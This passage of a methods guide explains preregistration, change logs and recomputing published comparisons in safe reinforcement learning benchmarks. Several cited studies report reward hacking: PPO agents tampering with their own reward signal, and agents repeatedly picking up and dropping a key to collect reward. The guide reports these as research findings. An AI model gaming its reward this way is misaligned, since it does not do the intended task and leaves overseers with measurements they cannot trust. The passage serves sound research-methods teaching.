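where m is the number of test answers and the prompts are fixed. Repeated fine-tuning of one model reveals only the last two terms. Suppose the initial training contributes a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and fine-tuning contributes 3. With very many test answers, the full standard deviation is 5 points, but the repeats would show only 3. Their spread is still useful as an estimated minimum. If two training methods differ by 2 points after one run each, and repeated fine-tuning alone has a standard deviation of 3, the comparison does not show which method is safer.

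## Writing the plan and checking a finished comparison

Many of the distortions described so far arise because someone chose part of the reporting rule after seeing the results. *Preregistration* guards against this. Researchers write down their hypotheses, experiments and analysis in advance, time-stamp the document, follow it as closely as they can and report every departure. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) traces the practice to clinical trials. After a paper is finished, readers can often still recompute its result under other reporting rules.

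### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers that lack its checklist. In it, the conference asks researchers to provide error bars or similar information, name the source of variation the bars capture, and say whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. It also asks whether the project used more computing than the paper reports, for example on failed runs. In the *Reproducibility Checklist* for its 2023 conference, AAAI asked for the number of runs behind each result. IJCAI, another conference, asks how many values the researchers tried for each setting and how they picked the final one.

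Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS question, which began as a simple request for error bars and grew longer in 2023 and 2024. The added detail is useful in safe reinforcement learning, though, because a standard error calculated over episodes instead of runs can be far too small.

These checklists are for disclosure, not planning. NeurIPS accepts "No" if the authors give a good reason, such as the cost of computing. None of its items specifically covers the checkpoint, the smoothing or the choice of training length, so authors can complete the checklist even if they chose all three after seeing the results.

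### An example plan

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plan in two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training and tuning, but before the final test, they record the settings and seeds, any earlier access to the test data and any changes to the first-stage plan. A safety benchmark can use the same two stages, with pilot runs between them.

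This example compares PPO-Lagrangian with its PID version on PointGoal1:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Question | Which method gives the safer final policy after 10 million steps? |
| 2. Measure | Mean episode cost, with d = 25. Secondary measures: return, cost rate and mean excess in training |
| 3. Tuning | Four settings per method, three pilot seeds each. Keep the setting with the highest return among those within the limit, or the lowest cost if none is |
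| 4. Training length | 10 million steps for every run, in batches of 30,000 |
| 5. Checkpoint | Final policy |
| 6. Smoothing | None for the main result. Plots show raw curves and a 100-epoch average |
| 7. Seeds | 17 new seeds per method, with no additions |
| 8. Failed runs | After a hardware fault, repeat the same seed. If training diverges, keep the run and test its last saved policy |
| 9. Test | 300 new layouts per run, always taking the most likely action |
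| 10. Analysis | One mean per run, then a two-sided Welch's t-test at the 5% level and a 95% interval for the difference |
| 11. Conclusion | Call a method safer if the interval excludes zero and its return is at least 90% of the other's. If only the return falls short, report a trade-off. Otherwise report that the study found no difference |

The order matters because later entries depend on earlier ones. The number of seeds, for example, depends on the measure and on how much it varies between runs. The figure of 17 comes from the earlier power calculation, which assumed a true difference of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 between runs. The main experiment takes 340 million training steps and about 10 million test steps, and tuning takes another 240 million.

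Item 8 differs from the rule in *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of legal text classification with 18 seeds per condition. Its program repeats a seed up to twice after a hardware fault, but replaces the run with a backup seed if training itself fails. In a safety benchmark, replacing failed runs could remove the most dangerous policies from the comparison.

The last item has to cover every possible outcome. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), three of the five seeds in one condition fit none of the plan's three categories. The gap did no harm because the prediction failed regardless. In a closer comparison, the researchers would have had to invent a category after seeing the data.

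### Changes to the plan

After the pilot runs, the researcher may still change the settings, the training length, the smoothing window and the number of seeds. If the pilots show a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10, the study needs about 37 runs per method. A team that can run only 17 should state that it can reliably detect only differences of about 15 or more. The researcher should not change the measure, the cost limit or the rule for drawing a conclusion because one method looked better in the pilots.

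Pilot runs that shaped the plan cannot also serve as evidence for it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) trained PPO agents that could tamper with their own reward signal. A formula for predicting one kind of misbehaviour did not fit three early runs, so Metoyer redefined it, excluded those runs and tested the new version on others, where it also failed.

Once the main runs begin, the researcher should log every change with its date, the item it affects, the reason and what the researcher had already seen. Readers can then scrutinize late changes most closely. An entry might read: "After 9 of 34 runs, before anyone had looked at a cost: moved the remaining runs to another machine because of a memory fault." *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages in AI-written code, has a log of 20 entries. Thirteen came before the first live data check,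 six came after it but before anyone saw results by group, and one records a safety check made after the analysis.

Some changes to a plan are too large for a log entry. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which tests language models, permits changes that leave the requests, their order and the scoring untouched, and requires a new registration for any others. The researchers still waived one stopping rule and settled one label after seeing the outputs, and they disclose both.

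An unplanned result needs a statistical correction if the decision to report it depended on the data. Suppose a team adds a best-checkpoint result only because the final policy did badly. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) treats this as selective reporting. To correct for it, the team first specifies which outcomes would have led it to add the extra result, then calculates an interval that accounts for this selection.

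Software can enforce part of the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program will not start an experiment if the protocol file differs from the registered copy. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of financial prediction, uses software that withholds the test outcomes if anyone has altered earlier log entries.

Readers may also want proof of when the researchers wrote the plan. Metoyer publishes a *hash* of each plan, a short code that changes if the file changes. Readers can use it to check that the released file matches the one Metoyer hashed, but they have to trust Metoyer for the date. For *Luck Is Not Skill*, two outside authorities time-stamped the hash. The researchers disclose that they wrote that plan after the first main run and had already seen some results on the test tasks.

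### Recomputing a published comparison

Suppose a paper compares two methods with a cost limit of 25, and its plot shows these mean costs:

| Steps (millions) | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 32 | 18 | 28 |
| Method B | 27 | 26 | 24 |

The paper reports the final cost and concludes that B is safer. A reader can apply other rules to the same six numbers:

| Rule | A | B | Lower | Within the limit |
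|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 28 | 24 | B | B only |
| Average of the three readings | 26.0 | 25.7 | B | Neither |
| Mean excess over 25 | 3.3 | 1.0 | B | Not applicable |
| Best checkpoint (lowest cost) | 18 | 24 | A | Both |
| Final cost if training stops at 9 million | 18 | 26 | A | A only |

For the mean excess, A exceeds the limit by 7, 0 and 3, and B by 2, 1 and 0.

Before doing this, the reader should check whether the plotted curve is already smoothed, because a smoothed curve doesn't show the raw readings. If the plot can be read only to the nearest unit, the difference of 0.3 in the second row is also too small to determine.

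A curve averaged over seeds gives the exact final cost and three-point average, but not the exact mean excess or best checkpoint. Suppose A's curve averages two runs, with costs of 40, 10 and 30 in one and 24, 26 and 26 in the other. The runs' mean excesses are 6.7 and 0.7, which average 3.7, but the curve gives 3.3. Their lowest costs are 10 and 24, which average 17, but the curve gives 18. Like smoothing, averaging can lower the measured excess but never raise it, and here it also overstates the lowest cost. Calculating both measures from each run's log avoids these errors.

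The logs can also be used to compute a 95% interval for the difference at each checkpoint, which is about ±7 with 17 runs per method and a standard deviation of 10. At 10 million steps, B's cost is lower by 4, and the interval runs from 3 in A's favour to 11 in B's. At 9 million, A's cost is lower by 8, with an interval from 1 to 15. Someone who looked at the curve and stopped there could report a significant advantage for A, although the planned endpoint shows no clear difference.

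### Presenting many rules

A table that compares results under several reporting rules should list the planned rule first and label it as planned. Each row should give the difference, its interval and when it matters, because the rules suit different readers. The best checkpoint matters to someone who can test several policies, and the row for 9 million steps matters to someone whose budget was 9 million from the start. The table should also note that the mean excess covers only three late readings and that the best-checkpoint costs still need a fresh test.

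B has the lower cost under three of the five rules, but this count shouldn't decide the comparison, because anyone can change it by choosing which rules to include. Adding the average of the last two readings (23 for A, 25 for B) ties the count at three each. Adding the cost at 8 million as well puts B ahead again, four to three.

The rows also share data. Both of A's wins depend on the same reading of 18. If that reading had been 27, B would have had the lower cost under all five rules. Metoyer had a similar problem with 94 registered predictions, of which 60 came true. Five of the failures concerned a single outcome, so Metoyer grouped the predictions into 23 hypotheses, of which 14 had support.

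*Multiverse analysis* extends the table to every reasonable combination of choices. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) defines reasonable choices as those with firm theoretical and statistical support. Five decisions with four options each already give 1,024 analyses. A common way to show the results is a *specification curve*, which sorts them by size and marks underneath which choices produced each one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) uses six of these plots for one study with 960 combinations.

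Changing one choice at a time can miss interactions between choices. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) found that decisions about how to evaluate a single model can interact strongly in their effect on its fairness score. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found that claims about which of several training algorithms was better depended heavily on the learning rate. Testing other training settings requires new runs, but most reporting rules can be tested on the existing logs.

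### Signs of a fragile result

- **One reading or one run decides the order.** The reader can leave out each run in turn. In the five-seed example from the section on seeds, where two methods had mean costs of 25 and 33, the gap stays between 6 and 10.3 whichever run is missing. That order does not depend on a single seed.
- **The evidence changes with the window.** Tetteh and Fleming tested whether a confidence gate, which scales the image-based reward bonus, reduced cost. The p-value was 0.30 at the final epoch and 0.10 over the last ten.
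- **The researcher chose the baseline after training.** Liu's combined controller beat the selected single agent by 42 points on a balancing task but scored 294 points less than the best one. Liu therefore labels the comparison exploratory.
- **The difference is significant but negligible.** In one of Metoyer's tests, p was 0.005, but the average success rates over training were 2.5% and 2.2%. Neither method had learned the task, and Metoyer excluded the result as evidence.
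- **The paper departs from its plan without explanation.** *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for comparing a study's registration with the finished paper.

An unexplained training length, a missing run or a low cost with little task progress also calls for a closer look.

### Data to release

A plot of averages is not enough for a full check. Others need these files:

- the training log, with one row per episode giving the method, seed, step count, cost, length and return without any added bonus
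- the test log, with the checkpoint, layout and way of choosing actions for every episode
- saved policies from regular points in training, including the final one
- the code, software versions and settings, with those tried and rejected
- the plan, the log of changes, and the records of pilot and failed runs

Storage is not an obstacle for tasks of this size. In the example plan, the training log has 340,000 rows, or 34 megabytes at 100 bytes per row. A policy network with 60 inputs and two layers of 256 units takes about a third of a megabyte, so saving the network every tenth epoch in all 34 runs takes roughly 0.4 gigabytes.

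A checklist from McGill University also has an item for the exact command that produces each result. Metoyer goes further and lists the source file and field for every number in the paper.

Recording each test episode separately can reveal errors that don't show up in averages. Metoyer's early tests ran 16 copies of the environment at once and kept the first episodes to finish, which favoured short, successful ones. Correcting this lowered one method's success score from 0.845 to 0.787, though the ranking stayed the same. In a safety test, the same error would distort the mean cost if short episodes were safer or more dangerous than long ones.

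Some data should stay private. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) keeps its full question set private so that future language models aren't trained on it. Its public code has no development history because that history would have included the questions. An outside time stamp on the plan is especially useful when the development history isn't public.

### Do fixed plans slow research?

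Researchers developing a new method often don't know which measure or setting will matter until they have tried several. A fixed plan can hold them to a choice they later regret. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their template. One student kept the planned method for filling in missing data after deciding that a different method was better. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that even psychologists debate whether preregistration suits the development of computational methods.

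How long a plan takes depends on its kind. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, favour registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the results exist, and see slower science as a benefit. A time-stamped file requires no wait for review. Metoyer reports that three successive plans were complete within 14 hours. Those experiments were quick to run, however, and a mistake in the plan wastes more time when each run takes days. Pilot runs make such mistakes less likely.

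The main reply to the objection is that researchers can label exploratory and confirmatory runs separately. In exploratory work, they may change anything at any time and publish what they find as a suggestion. If a finding looks important, they write a plan and test the finding on new seeds. Metoyer did this with an unexpected result. Agents had learned to pick up and drop a key repeatedly for reward in 27 of 60 runs with a common rescaling step in PPO, and in none of 60 without it. Metoyer registered that difference as a prediction for the next round, where the behavior appeared in 9 of 20 new runs with the step and none of 20 without it.
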